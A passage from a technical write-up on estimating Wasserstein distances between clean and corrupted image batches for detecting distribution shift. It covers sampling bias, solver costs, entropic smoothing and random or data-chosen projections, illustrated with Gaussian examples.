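Adding noise to images raises their intrinsic dimension. Ong and colleagues placed a six-dimensional sphere in 11-dimensional space, and noise of standard deviation 0.1 raised their estimate of its dimension from 6.1 to 8.5. Strictly speaking, independent pixel noise of any strength raises the dimension to the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for 32 by 32 colour images. The comparison with clean images might therefore converge at the rate for 3,072 dimensions.

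Hundrieser and colleagues prove that the convergence rate depends on the simpler of the two distributions, however complicated the other is. Their example is one set of points in a plane and another spread through the space around it. Under the squared cost, each point of the second set can be projected perpendicularly onto the plane and then paired with a point there. The squared distance to the plane is the same whatever the pairing, so its contribution is a plain average, which converges as n^(-1/2). Dimension affects only the matching within the plane, which is two-dimensional.

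The same is true of the half-flat Gaussian. Noise of 0.1 in its 1,536 flat directions adds 15.4 to the squared distance however the images are paired, and a thousand noisy images are enough to estimate this contribution to within about 0.02. The full estimate converges more slowly because the images must also be matched in the directions where clean images vary.

In the extreme case where a batch contains only copies of a few images, the theory gives a convergence rate of n^(-1/2) for the squared distance in any number of dimensions. This is why a thousand images were enough for an accurate value when the batch contained only copies of the mean image.

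A large shift also makes the error shrink faster as the number of images grows. Chizat and colleagues showed in 2020 that the plug-in estimate of the *squared* W2 has an error of order n^(-2/d) when d is above 4. Dividing that error by the sum of the true and estimated distances gives the error in W2 itself. If the true W2 is at least δ, the error in W2 is therefore at most of order n^(-2/d)/δ. Halving this bound takes 2^(d/2) times as many images, which for d = 26 is 8,192 times as many instead of 67 million. For a clean batch, δ is zero and the advantage disappears. This faster rate is consistent with the lower bound of Niles-Weed and Rigollet, because the distributions in their proof move closer together as n grows.

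Combining the two results gives an error of order n^(-2/s)/δ when clean images of intrinsic dimension s are compared with a noisy version of them. This rate does not depend on the 3,072 dimensions that the noise fills. The result requires pixel values to be bounded, which they are, and clean images to lie on a smooth surface, which is an idealisation. It also requires one of the two sets to be clean, so it does not apply if the reference set already contains sensor noise, because both distributions then fill pixel space.

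Hundrieser and colleagues tested the principle on uniform distributions over cubes and spheres. They gave one distribution 10 dimensions and the other between 1 and 10, used up to 2,048 points and repeated each simulation 2,000 times. The smaller dimension set the rate, as predicted. The pattern held when the more complex distribution had 100 or 1,000 dimensions, but the results fluctuated more and the predicted rate typically appeared only in larger samples.

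### Large bias, small variance

The plug-in estimate of the Wasserstein distance can be far from the true distance, but it varies little from batch to batch, which makes small batches useful.

Niles-Weed and Rigollet give an exact condition for it. For p between 1 and 2, suppose that P satisfies

$$W_p(R,P)\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D(R\,\|\,P)}\quad\text{for every distribution }R,$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Probabilists call this a transport inequality. It holds if and only if, for every n, W_p(P_n, P) is subgaussian with variance parameter σ²/n, which means that its deviations from its mean are no larger than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ/√n. The number of dimensions doesn't appear.

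A standard normal distribution satisfies the inequality for W2 with σ = 1 in any dimension. The corresponding limit on the variation of the plug-in estimate between two samples is √(2/n), or 0.045 for n = 1,000. In the Gaussian example, the estimate is wrong by more than 75, but it varies by less than a thousandth of that from one pair of clean samples to the next.

Photographs may not satisfy the inequality with a small σ. Weed and Bach proved a cruder bound that holds for any distribution on a bounded region. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, two 32 by 32 colour images are at most 55.4 apart. For a sample of 1,000 images, the probability that W1(P_n, P) exceeds its mean by more than 2.8, which is 5% of that maximum distance, is then below 1%.

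Because the plug-in value is this stable, an operator can notice shifts far smaller than its bias. Suppose the brightness fault, with its true W2 of 5.54, affects the second sample in the Gaussian example. Adding the same pattern to every image changes the total squared distance of every pairing by the same amount, so the best pairing stays the best. On average the squared plug-in value rises by 5.54², or 30.7. Since the squared value was already near 77², the plug-in W2 rises by only about 0.2, but that is more than four times the limit of 0.045 on its standard deviation. A thousand images are therefore enough to detect the fault if the operator knows what value a clean batch gets. The obvious next step is to subtract that clean value from the plug-in W2, or its square from the squared plug-in value.

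Comparing different kinds of fault is harder. Noise of 0.1 moves every image by about 5.54, and a thousand points are too few for the pairing to make up for it, so the squared plug-in value again rises by about 30. The reading also rises by about 0.2 again, although the true W2 for this noise is only 0.28, a twentieth of the value for the brightness fault. An operator with only these two readings would think the faults equally large. Within one kind of fault, the readings are in the right order. For example, doubling the noise to 0.2 raises the reading by about 0.8.

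## What the computation costs and how solvers reduce it

Once the images are collected, a program has to find the best pairing between the shifted batch and the training images. A faster solver returns the plug-in estimate sooner but doesn't reduce its sampling error. Some solvers compute a modified quantity instead, which may need fewer images to estimate.

### The exact calculation

The program first builds a cost matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the squared distance between reference image i and batch image j. For two images x and y, the squared distance is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y, so nearly all the computation goes into the dot products. Each dot product takes d multiplications, and the whole matrix takes about n²d.

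The program then solves an assignment problem, which means choosing exactly one entry from each row and column so that their sum is as small as possible. The classical Hungarian algorithm gives each reference image a number f_i and each batch image a number g_j, such that f_i + g_j never exceeds C_ij. The sum of these numbers is a lower bound on the total cost of any pairing. The algorithm adds one pair at a time, adjusting the numbers, until it has a complete pairing whose total cost equals the bound. Each of the n additions takes about n² steps, so the algorithm takes roughly n³ steps. Minimum-cost-flow algorithms are often faster in practice, as Papp and Sherlock note, but their running time also grows roughly as n³.

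For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with d = 150,528, the costs are:

| | Grows as | n = 1,000 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for the cost matrix | n²d | 1.5 × 10^11 | 3.8 × 10^14 |
| Memory for the cost matrix, at 4 bytes per entry | n² | 4 MB | 10 GB |
| Steps for the assignment problem | n³ | 10^9 | 1.25 × 10^14 |

Only the first row depends on the number of pixels. Shrinking the images to 32 by 32 makes that row 49 times smaller.

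The first row has the largest counts, but a graphics processor (GPU) can compute many dot products at once. At 10^13 multiplications a second, the matrix for 50,000 images takes 38 seconds. The steps of the assignment problem mostly have to run one after another, and at a billion steps a second they take 35 hours for 50,000 images and about a second for 1,000. *cuRegOT* (2026), which presents a GPU solver, describes standard linear-programming solvers as prohibitive above about 10,000 points per set.

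### Entropic regularisation and the Sinkhorn iterations

The most common way to avoid the n³ step is to solve a slightly different problem. As Ramdas and colleagues recount, Marco Cuturi proposed in 2013 to add an entropy term to the transport problem, an idea that goes back to Schrödinger in 1931. In the form that Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSinkhorn*, use, the new problem is

$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P_n,Q_n)=\min_{\gamma}\Big\{\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}C_{ij}+\varepsilon\,D(\gamma\,\|\,P_n\otimes Q_n)\Big\},$$

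where γ runs over all couplings, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and P_n ⊗ Q_n is the coupling that spreads every image's mass evenly over the whole other set. The penalty pulls the solution towards this even spread. As ε goes to 0 the solution approaches the best pairing, and as ε goes to infinity it approaches the even spread.

The optimal coupling has the form γ_ij = exp((f_i + g_j − C_ij)/ε)/n², so the solver only has to find the 2n numbers f_i and g_j. The Sinkhorn algorithm does so as follows:

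1. Set every g_j to 0.
2. For each reference image, set f_i = −ε log((1/n) Σ_j exp((g_j − C_ij)/ε)). The mass leaving each reference image is now exactly 1/n.
3. For each batch image, compute g_j by the same formula with the roles swapped. The mass arriving at each batch image is now exactly 1/n, but the masses from step 2 are slightly off again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of masses are within a chosen tolerance of 1/n.

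The formula in step 2 is a smoothed minimum of C_ij − g_j over j. One round takes about n² operations, so a hundred rounds for 50,000 images take 500 times fewer operations than n³. A GPU can compute all the f_i in parallel.

A smaller ε needs more rounds. Halmos, Gold and colleagues note in *Hierarchical Refinement* (2025) that the number of rounds grows as a power of 1/ε, but only as log(1/ε) if the solver starts with a large ε and lowers it gradually.

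The choice of ε also depends on the scale of the costs. Klein, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *On Fitting Flow Models with Large Sinkhorn Couplings*, set ε to a multiple of the standard deviation of the entries of C, because adding a constant to every entry doesn't change the coupling. They also drop the terms ‖x‖² and ‖y‖² from the squared distance and keep only the dot products, which leaves the optimal coupling unchanged. In a test with 8,192 points, they shifted one set by 5 in every coordinate. With the full squared distance and a small ε, rounding errors kept the algorithm from converging within 50,000 rounds. Using only the dot products improved convergence.

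### The bias and the Sinkhorn divergence

The entropic penalty spreads mass even when none has to move. In the Gaussian example with variance 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the optimal entropic coupling of the clean distribution with itself at ε = 1 moves mass a root-mean-square distance of 36.7, although the true Wasserstein distance is zero.

The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts this bias:

$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(Q,Q)$$

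The Sinkhorn divergence takes three solves instead of one and equals zero when P and Q are the same. For the full Gaussian distributions at ε = 1, its square root is 5.54 for the brightness fault, the same as the true W2, and 0.27 for noise of 0.1, where the true W2 is 0.28.

A stronger penalty discards more of the difference between the distributions. As ε goes to infinity, S_ε with the squared cost keeps only the squared distance between the two means, so the brightness fault still gives 5.54 but the noise is no longer detected. Ramdas and colleagues show that if the cost is the unsquared Euclidean distance, S_ε tends to a multiple of the energy distance, which is zero only if the distributions are equal.

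### Why the dimension problem remains

In theory, entropic regularisation also solves the problem of sample size. *Smooth p-Wasserstein Distance* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Kato, 2021) cites two results from 2019. Genevay and colleagues proved that the entropic cost between two samples converges at the rate n^(-1/2) in any dimension, for smooth costs and distributions on a bounded region. Mena and Niles-Weed proved the same rate for the squared cost when the tails of the distributions are no heavier than a Gaussian's. By comparison, Chizat and colleagues proved that the plain squared W2 converges at the rate n^(-2/d).

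But both results hold for a fixed ε, and the constant in front of n^(-1/2) must grow as ε shrinks. The entropic cost approaches the true squared distance as ε goes to 0, so if one constant worked for every ε, a tiny ε would let us estimate the Wasserstein distance itself at nearly the rate n^(-1/2), which the lower bound of Niles-Weed and Rigollet rules out.

The Gaussian example shows how large the effect is. When OT_ε compares a sample with itself, every image can stay where it is, at no cost except a penalty of ε log n. The two subtracted terms therefore remove at most ε log n, and

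$$S_\varepsilon(P_n,Q_n)\ \ge\ W_2^2(P_n,Q_n)-\varepsilon\log n.$$

For two clean samples of 1,000 images, the squared plug-in value is at least 75.5², or about 5,700, and log n is 6.9. At ε = 1 the subtraction therefore removes almost nothing, and a clean batch still gets a value above 75. The value falls to zero only when ε is at least 825. With that much smoothing, noise of 0.1 gets a value of only 0.02, a fourteenth of the true distance, even when computed from the full distributions. Data that vary in fewer dimensions need less smoothing because their plug-in bias is smaller.

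### Gaussian smoothing

Another way to smooth the problem is to add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to both distributions and take the Wasserstein distance between the results. Nietert and colleagues prove that the smoothed distance between a sample of n points and the distribution it was drawn from falls as n^(-1/2) in any dimension, if the distribution's tails are light enough.

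The error again depends on the smoothing strength σ. They show that smoothing changes W2 by at most 2σ√(d + 6). For d = 3,072 and σ = 0.1, this limit is 11.1, twice the distance of the brightness fault. To get the n^(-1/2) rate, they compare the smoothed distance with a quantity that is easier to analyse. This comparison contains the factor exp(E‖X‖²/(4σ²)), where E‖X‖² is the mean squared distance from the mean. In the Gaussian example, the factor has more than 33,000 digits. They call the comparison a theoretical tool, not a practical guarantee, so the actual error may be far smaller than the factor suggests.

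Smoothing also hides noise faults, since both distributions now contain noise. In the half-flat example, where clean images have zero variance in 1,536 directions, smoothing with σ = 0.1 lowers the distance for noise of 0.1 from 3.9 to 1.6. Adding noise once to each image and running an ordinary solver doesn't help, because the noisy images are n samples from a distribution that fills all 3,072 dimensions, so convergence is slow again. The fast rate applies when each image is replaced by a Gaussian distribution, which an assignment solver can't handle directly.

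### Averaging over small batches

A simpler way to save time is to split the images into small batches, solve the assignment exactly within each batch and average the results. Splitting 50,000 images into fifty batches of 1,000 reduces the number of steps from 1.25 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^10, a factor of 2,500.

The average has the same bias as the small batches. The fifty pairings together form a valid pairing of the full sets, so their average squared distance can't be lower than that of the best full pairing. Halmos and colleagues describe the bias as significant because a batch represents the overall alignment poorly, and averaging more batches doesn't reduce it.

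For detecting a shift, however, the average can be almost as good as the full calculation if the operator compares it with an average over clean batches of the same size. In the Gaussian example, averaging fifty independent batches of 1,000 images lowers the limit on the standard deviation from 0.045 to 0.0063, the same as for a single solve with 50,000 images, and the brightness fault still raises the value by about 0.2.

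### Neural critics

The dual form of W1 replaces the pairing with a search over 1-Lipschitz functions. A neural network, called the critic in a Wasserstein GAN, can approximate the best function. A common version of this GAN adds a *gradient penalty* to the training objective, which discourages the critic from changing faster or slower than the ground cost.

Stanczuk and colleagues tested whether such a critic finds the distance. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and used linear programming to compute the exact W1 between them, 41.21. They then trained critics for 300,000 updates on random batches of 64 images. Because the penalty enforces the Lipschitz condition only approximately, they divided each result by the steepest gradient they found. The estimates were about ten times too small, and changing the network, batch size, learning rate or penalty strength didn't fix this.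 Even for a mixture of eight Gaussians in two dimensions, the exact distance was 6.92 times the critic's final value.

A poorly trained critic is expected to underestimate the distance, since it gives a loose lower bound. This isn't necessarily a problem for monitoring. If both sets were ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the true distance between their distributions was zero, and most of the 41.21 was sampling bias. A critic that fails to fit that bias could still respond to a real shift. But its value also depends on how its training went, so values are hard to compare between batches.

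Another kind of critic avoids the Lipschitz condition. It trains one function f without constraints and computes a second function, evaluated at x, as the smallest value of ‖x − y‖ − f(y) over the images y in the batch. Stanczuk and colleagues found that this version closely matches the exact W1 between two small batches of faces. It therefore has the same bias as the plug-in estimate, and an exact solver is already fast for batches that small.

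### What solvers of 2025 and 2026 can handle

Memory used to limit how many points Sinkhorn solvers could handle. *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (2018) reports that the cost matrix no longer fits in GPU memory above about 10,000 points per set. Newer solvers don't store this matrix. FlashSinkhorn loads small blocks of points into the GPU's fastest memory, computes their distances, updates the sums for step 2 and discards the distances. Ye and colleagues used it to run ten rounds on 10,000 points with 64 coordinates in 8.2 milliseconds on one A100 GPU, compared with 54 for a solver that stores the matrix. With 60,000 points of 512 coordinates, FlashSinkhorn needed less than 1 GB of memory.

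These solvers recompute the distances in every round, so the number of pixels affects every round, not just the first step. For a thousand full-size photographs, it makes more sense to compute the distance matrix once and store it. FlashSinkhorn also relies on writing the cost as a dot product, so it works for W2 but not for W1 with Euclidean distance.

Klein and colleagues divided the points among eight GPUs and computed Sinkhorn couplings for up to 2,097,152 points per set, in 32 to 256 dimensions. To train image generators, they also coupled random noise with images, using up to 524,288 points in 3,072 dimensions and 131,072 points in 12,288 dimensions. Sinkhorn couplings can therefore be computed on the raw pixels of small images.

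For points with few coordinates, *FlashSinkhorn 2* (Ye, Lim and colleagues, 2026) first solves the problem for the centres of groups of points and then corrects the result for the individual points. This solver reached the required accuracy on all 32 test problems, while an established multiscale solver did so on 10. Other recent solvers leave out the entropy penalty. *GPU-Accelerated Bregman Douglas-Rachford Splitting for Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) describes several that solve the original linear program on GPUs, mostly by multiplying matrices and vectors.

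Hierarchical Refinement also addresses the original problem and returns a one-to-one pairing. It divides both sets into corresponding groups, with the goal of keeping each point with its optimal partner, and keeps dividing them until only pairs of points remain. Memory use grows in proportion to n, and running time in proportion to n log n. The final pairing is optimal if every division is, but the method that finds the divisions doesn't guarantee optimal ones. On three test problems with 512 points, the transport cost was at most 2% above the exact optimum. Halmos and colleagues paired two sets of 84,172 points in two dimensions in 10 minutes and 6 seconds on one A100 GPU.

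They also tested the method on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, each represented by 2,048 features from a ResNet-50. They split the photographs at random into two halves and paired images across them at an average transport cost of 18.97, compared with 24.12 for an earlier approximate method. Both halves came from the same distribution, so the true distance was zero. A better solver might lower the 18.97 slightly, but most of it is probably sampling bias, which remains even with about 640,000 images in each half.

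## Projecting images onto a random subspace

Even a fast solver has to handle every pixel value of every image. Projection shortens the images first, by replacing their d pixel values with k weighted sums. The operator chooses k and draws the weights at random:

1. Fill a matrix of k rows and d columns with independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
2. Make the rows perpendicular to each other and scale each to length 1. The resulting matrix V defines an orthonormal projection onto a subspace that is equally likely to point in any direction.
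3. Multiply every image in the reference set and in the batch by V.
4. Compute the Wasserstein distance between the two projected sets, now in k dimensions.

Both sets need the same V, and so does every other batch in the comparison, because another draw would give somewhat different distances.

Projecting n images takes nkd multiplications, while computing the cost matrix for the unprojected images takes n²d. Projection therefore saves multiplications only when k is less than about n, even if the operator has already projected the reference set. For 1,000 greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels (d = 50,176), projection with k = 50 saves about 95% of the multiplications. Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023) chose k = 5,000 for SuperStAR in *Take Me Home*, another version of their paper. With that k, projecting the 1,000 images alone takes five times as many multiplications as computing the full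 cost matrix. It can still save multiplications for larger batches, or for solvers that recompute the distances in every round. Solving the assignment problem takes about n³ steps with or without projection.

### Projection never increases the distance

Write V_♯P for the distribution of the projected images. Cai and Lim (2020), in *Distances between probability distributions of different dimensions*, prove that

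$$W_p(V_\sharp P,V_\sharp Q)\le W_p(P,Q).$$

The proof takes an optimal coupling of P and Q and projects both points in each pair, which gives a coupling of the projected distributions. V never lengthens a vector, so the transport distance under this coupling is at most W_p(P, Q). An optimal coupling of the projected distributions may give a smaller distance.

A large distance between the projected distributions therefore proves that the original distributions are at least as far apart, but a small distance does little to show that the originals are close. *Dimension-free regimes for unadjusted Langevin in ridge-separable models* (2026) notes that averages over random projections also give only weak guarantees about the full distributions. In the Gaussian example with variance 1 in every direction, pixel noise of 0.1 contributes 0.005 per direction. After projection to 50 dimensions, W2 is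 0.035 whether the images have 3,072 pixel values or three million, while the full distance is 0.28 in the first case and 8.6 in the second.

### How much a random projection shrinks

Suppose a fault adds the same pattern to every image, and scale that pattern to length 1. Projecting it from d dimensions onto a random k-dimensional subspace gives the same distribution of lengths as projecting a random unit vector onto the first k axes. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so by symmetry each squared coordinate of the random vector averages 1/d. The first k add up to k/d on average, so the projected length is typically √(k/d). That is 0.32 when going from 50,176 to 5,000 dimensions and 0.13 from 3,072 to 50.

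Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare bound the deviations from this value. The probability that the squared length falls below β times k/d, for β < 1, is at most exp((k/2)(1 − β + log β)), and the same expression bounds the probability that it exceeds β times k/d for β > 1. With k = 5,000, the squared length differs from k/d by more than 10% in at most one draw in 100,000. With k = 50, the standard deviation is about 20% of the mean for the squared length and about 10% for the length.

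*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) compares margins between the internal vectors of a language model, GPT-2 Small, before and after random projection, and finds the factor of √(k/d) that the rule predicts.

Multiplying the projected vectors by √(d/k), as in lecture notes from the University of Utah, undoes the typical shrinkage. The rescaled values are in the original units, but they no longer give a lower bound, because some vectors become longer than they were before projection.

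### Does projection keep two distances in order?

An operator who only wants to rank batches can accept smaller distances as long as their order stays the same. Lin and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this as a corollary of the contraction result. Suppose one pair of distributions is farther apart than another. If projection reduces the farther pair's distance by no more than it reduces the nearer pair's, the farther pair remains farther apart.

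This is true, but the operator can't check the condition from the projections, because computing either loss requires the full distance. An operator who had both full distances could compare them directly.

The condition also fails in the most ordinary case. If distances of 10 and 5 both shrink to 0.32 of their size, they become 3.2 and 1.6. The order stays the same, even though the farther pair has lost 6.8 and the nearer one 3.4. Keeping the order requires only that the farther pair's extra loss be no larger than the original gap between the two distances.

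A random projection can reverse the order of two distances that are close. Suppose one fault adds a pattern of length 5.54 and another adds a perpendicular pattern of length 5.0. In about a quarter of random projections from 3,072 to 50 dimensions, the weaker fault ends up farther from the clean images. This practically never happens in projections from 50,176 to 5,000 dimensions.

Some reversals in the ranking of faults happen in almost every draw of the subspace. In the half-flat Gaussian, where clean images have variance 0 in half of the directions and 1 in the rest, noise with standard deviation 0.1 gives a W2 of 3.9, and a brightness fault of 0.05 gives 2.8. A random 50-dimensional subspace mixes the flat directions with the others, so clean images have a variance of about 0.5 along every axis, and the noise raises it only to 0.51. After projection, the distance is 0.05 for the noise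 and 0.35 for the brightness fault. Rescaling by √(d/k) would bring the noise up to only 0.4, a tenth of its true distance. If photographs resemble the half-flat case, as they probably do, a random projection hides much of what makes noise easy to distinguish from clean images.

### A distance of zero that proves nothing

Lin and colleagues also give an informal argument based on what they call the Cai–Lim distance, which compares distributions with different numbers of dimensions. For a distribution R in k dimensions and P in d dimensions, it is the smallest Wasserstein distance between R and any orthonormal projection of P, allowing the projected points to be shifted by a constant. Cai and Lim show that this equals the smallest Wasserstein distance between P and any extension of R to d dimensions.

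The Cai–Lim distance between P and any orthonormal projection of P is zero by definition. Lin and colleagues take this to suggest that the projection preserves information about the distance between two distributions, but that doesn't follow, because the calculation doesn't involve the second distribution, Q. The distance is zero even when P is projected onto a single direction in which P and Q happen to agree.

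Cai and Lim show that when both distributions have the same number of dimensions, their distance is zero exactly when one distribution is a rotated and translated copy of the other. The brightness fault is a translation, so a uniformly brightened batch is at distance zero from the training distribution. This is reasonable for Cai and Lim's purpose of comparing distributions with no common coordinates, but it means the measure cannot be used as evidence that projection preserves shifts.

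### The MNIST test and the question of scale

Lin and colleagues also tested the projection on handwritten digits. They shrank MNIST images to 24 by 24 pixels and projected the 576 values to 50 dimensions. They computed the plug-in estimate of the distance between clean and corrupted digits for several strengths of Gaussian noise, impulse noise and Gaussian blur, over a range of sample sizes and with five trials each. They repeated this with a Gaussian projection, which skips step 2 of the procedure, and with a sparse projection, whose matrix is mostly zeros. They concluded that the orthonormal projection "better preserves distributional information than the alternatives".

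But the three kinds of matrix usually have different scales. In scikit-learn's *Random Projection* module, the entries of a Gaussian matrix have variance 1/k, which keeps squared lengths the same on average. An orthonormal projection from 576 to 50 dimensions shrinks lengths to about 0.29 of their original size, so the same digits would give values 3.4 times smaller than with the Gaussian matrix. If the Gaussian entries had variance 1 instead, the factor would be 24. Lin and colleagues don't state which scaling they used.

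Scaling all the distances by a constant factor doesn't change their rankings or ratios, but it changes how they look on a plot. With an orthonormal projection, the sampling bias and the scatter between trials shrink by the same factor as the distance, so on a common axis the orthonormal curves would seem to settle sooner and vary less, even though they contain no more information.

Once the scales match, orthonormal and Gaussian projections should differ little. For a single vector, the projected length varies from draw to draw by about 9.5% with an orthonormal matrix and 10% with a Gaussian one. The Gaussian matrix also stretches some directions within the subspace more than others, here by about 0.7 to 1.3 times the average, which gives the orthonormal projection a small advantage. The general theory is nearly the same for both. *Random projections for linear programming* (2017) applies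 the same lemma about lengths to orthogonal projections and the other common random matrices. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) requires only that the projection treat all directions equally and that the projected length of each fixed vector stay close to its average.

A fairer test would divide each corrupted value by the clean value for the same projection and sample size, or divide the gap between them by the scatter across trials. Neither ratio depends on the scale. Until someone repeats the experiment that way, scale is enough to explain the MNIST result.

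### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and the best pairing

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends the result about one vector to a whole dataset. *Differentially Private Wasserstein Barycenters* (2025) states that N points can be mapped linearly into k dimensions, with k proportional to (log N)/γ², while preserving every pairwise distance to within a factor of 1 + γ. The required k does not depend on the original dimension d. The proof applies the bound for one vector to the difference between each pair of points. There are about N²/2 pairs, but the probability of a large error for each pair falls exponentially with k, so a k proportional to log N is enough for all of them.

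The lemma also bounds the error of the plug-in estimate. If every distance between a reference image and a batch image is correct to within 10% after rescaling, so is the average distance for every pairing, and so is the smallest of these averages. This holds for any set of images, whereas principal component analysis typically has no such worst-case guarantee.

However, the constants are large. At scikit-learn's default accuracy, which allows squared distances to change by 10%, a set of 100 images needs 3,947 dimensions and a set of 2,000 needs about 6,500, both more than the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image. The guarantee is conservative, and smaller values of k often work, but it doesn't justify projecting images this small.

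In *Dimensionality Reduction for Wasserstein Barycenter*, Izzo, Silwal and Zhou (2021) show that the dependence on log n can't be avoided. They construct pairs of n-point sets for which a random projection to far fewer than log n dimensions greatly shrinks the Wasserstein distance. For some sets, the best pairing after projection is a very poor one for the original points. In so few dimensions, many points that were far apart land close together by chance, and the solver pairs them.

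Izzo and colleagues also tested projection on images, but for computing a Wasserstein barycenter, a distribution that minimises the average transport cost to several given distributions. They used 698 face images of 4,096 pixels, divided into left-facing and right-facing, and about 10,000 MNIST digits of 784 pixels, divided by digit. They found each solution in a projected space and then measured its cost with the original pixels. With 30 dimensions, the cost was 5% higher than for a solution found without projection. The computation took 9% of the original time for the faces and 73% for the digits.

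This experiment supports using the projection to find a transport plan, then measuring the plan's cost in the original space. For a batch of images, an operator can find the best pairing in k dimensions and compute its transport cost from the full images. The result is an upper limit on the full plug-in estimate because the pairing is valid. The unscaled projected value is a lower limit.

Projection can also reduce the computation needed to measure distances between points that have already been paired. *Orthogonal Estimation of Wasserstein Distances* (2019) pairs points using one-dimensional projections, then estimates the distances between them by pooling many random directions. This estimate is unbiased for squared distances. Searching for the best pairing in the projected space introduces bias, because the search favours pairs that the projection happened to shorten.

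### Why projection doesn't reduce the number of images needed

Lin and colleagues project the images partly in the hope that fewer dimensions will allow an accurate estimate from fewer images. In theory, the projected estimate does converge faster, but it converges to the projected distance, which may be much smaller than the original one. The faster rate also doesn't help at practical values of k. At the rate n^(-1/k), halving the error in 50 dimensions takes 2^50 (about 10^15) times as many images. If clean images have an intrinsic dimension below k, a random projection normally preserves that dimension, so the rate doesn't improve at all.

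The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma leads to the same conclusion. A projection that preserves all distances between the sampled images also preserves the plug-in estimate computed from them, including its bias, so it would have to change those distances to remove the bias.

The Gaussian example with variance 1 in all 3,072 directions gives the numbers. After projection to k = 50, clean images follow a Gaussian with variance 1 in 50 directions. For two sets of 1,000 images, the values before and after are:

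| | 3,072 dimensions | 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| True W2 for the brightness fault of 0.1 | 5.54 | about 0.71 |
| No-shift baseline | 75.5 to 78.4 | 7 to 10 |
| Fault as a share of the baseline | 7% | 7% to 10% |
| Rise in the plug-in W2 due to the fault | 0.2 | about 0.03 |
| Limit on its standard deviation | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The no-shift baseline is the plug-in estimate between two clean samples. If the projection had shrunk it by a factor of exactly √(k/d), it would be 9.6 to 10. The baseline can fall further because the solver picks pairs whose distances the projection shortened by chance, but the fault is still a small fraction of the baseline.

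The last two rows matter more for detection. After projection, the rise due to the fault is smaller than the limit on the standard deviation, so a batch of 1,000 images is no longer enough to detect the fault reliably. Projection shrinks the rise without reducing the sampling variation, because the clean images still have variance 1 in every remaining direction. For the rise to reach twice the limit, k would have to be about 600.

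Using more images can make a ranking worse. For the half-flat Gaussian projected to 50 dimensions, the true distances wrongly rank noise of 0.1 far below a brightness fault of 0.05. But with 1,000 images in each set, the noise raises the squared plug-in value by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 and the brightness fault raises it by only about 0.13, which is the right order. This happens because the plug-in values still reflect the distances between individual images, which the projection roughly preserves. With a vast number of images, the plug-in values would approach the true projected distances and the order would reverse.

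Projection harms detection much less when clean images vary in few directions. Suppose they have variance 1 in only 26 of the 3,072 directions. Projecting to 50 dimensions then shrinks the spread of the clean images along with the fault. The brightness fault still raises the plug-in W2 by at least 0.2, while the upper bound on the estimate's standard deviation falls to about 0.01. An operator could easily detect this fault with a thousand images, and computing the cost matrix would take a small fraction of the original work. The plug-in estimate would still be no closer to the true distance than before.

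## Searching for the subspace where the data differ

A random subspace contains only a small part of most faults, because the operator draws it without looking at any images. The operator can instead choose the subspace from data, either by fitting it to the clean images before any batch arrives or by searching for the subspace in which the batch and the reference set differ most. For some faults the search works far better than a random projection, but it also finds differences between two clean sets.

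### Principal components of the clean images

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The first k components of the reference set preserve as much of the clean images' variance as any k directions can.

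A direction with high variance is a poor place to look for noise, however. By the Gaussian formula, noise with standard deviation s adds (√(σ² + s²) − σ)² to the squared W2 in a direction with clean standard deviation σ. For s = 0.1 this gives:

| Clean standard deviation | With noise | Contribution to squared W2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 0.000025 |
| 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.0017 |
| 0.01 | 0.1005 | 0.0082 |

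Principal component analysis keeps directions like the one in the top row and discards those like the one in the bottom row, which contribute about 330 times as much. In the half-flat Gaussian, where clean images have variance 1 in half of the directions and 0 in the rest, the first 50 components all have variance 1. Projecting onto them reduces the W2 for noise of 0.1 from 3.9 to 0.035, less than the 0.05 that remains in a random 50-dimensional subspace. The projection preserves much more of the brightness fault on real photographs. Overall brightness varies a lot between them, so the first few components probably contain most of it.

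Keeping the directions of *least* variance would give 0.71 for the noise, but the operator has to find those directions first. A thousand reference images vary in at most 999 directions, so in 3,072 dimensions their sample variance is zero in at least 2,073 directions, even if new clean images vary in all of them. In *On the Convergence Rate of Gaussianization with Random Rotations*, Draxler, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023) cite a general result that no method can reliably estimate the principal directions unless the images far outnumber the dimensions or further assumptions, such as sparsity, are made.

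### The k-dimensional Wasserstein distance

A search can use the batch as well as the clean images. The *k-dimensional Wasserstein distance* is the largest distance that any orthonormal projection to k dimensions can show:

$$\tilde W_{p,k}(P,Q)=\max_{U}\,W_p(U_\sharp P,\,U_\sharp Q)$$

Here U runs over all matrices with k perpendicular rows of length 1. Deshpande and colleagues introduced the case k = 1 in 2019 as the max-sliced Wasserstein distance. Okano and Imaizumi (2022), in *Inference for Projection-Based Wasserstein Distances on Finite Spaces*, call the general version the projection robust distance.

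The k-dimensional distance never falls as k grows, and it never exceeds the full distance, because projection can't increase a distance. Even for k = 1, it is zero only if P and Q are the same distribution, since two distributions whose projections agree in every direction are identical.

In Niles-Weed and Rigollet's *spiked transport model*, the k-dimensional distance equals the full distance. An image from P is X₁ + Z and an image from Q is X₂ + Z, where X₁ and X₂ lie in the same k-dimensional subspace and can have any distributions. Z is perpendicular to that subspace, independent of X₁ and X₂, and has the same distribution in both sums, so mass only has to move within the subspace.

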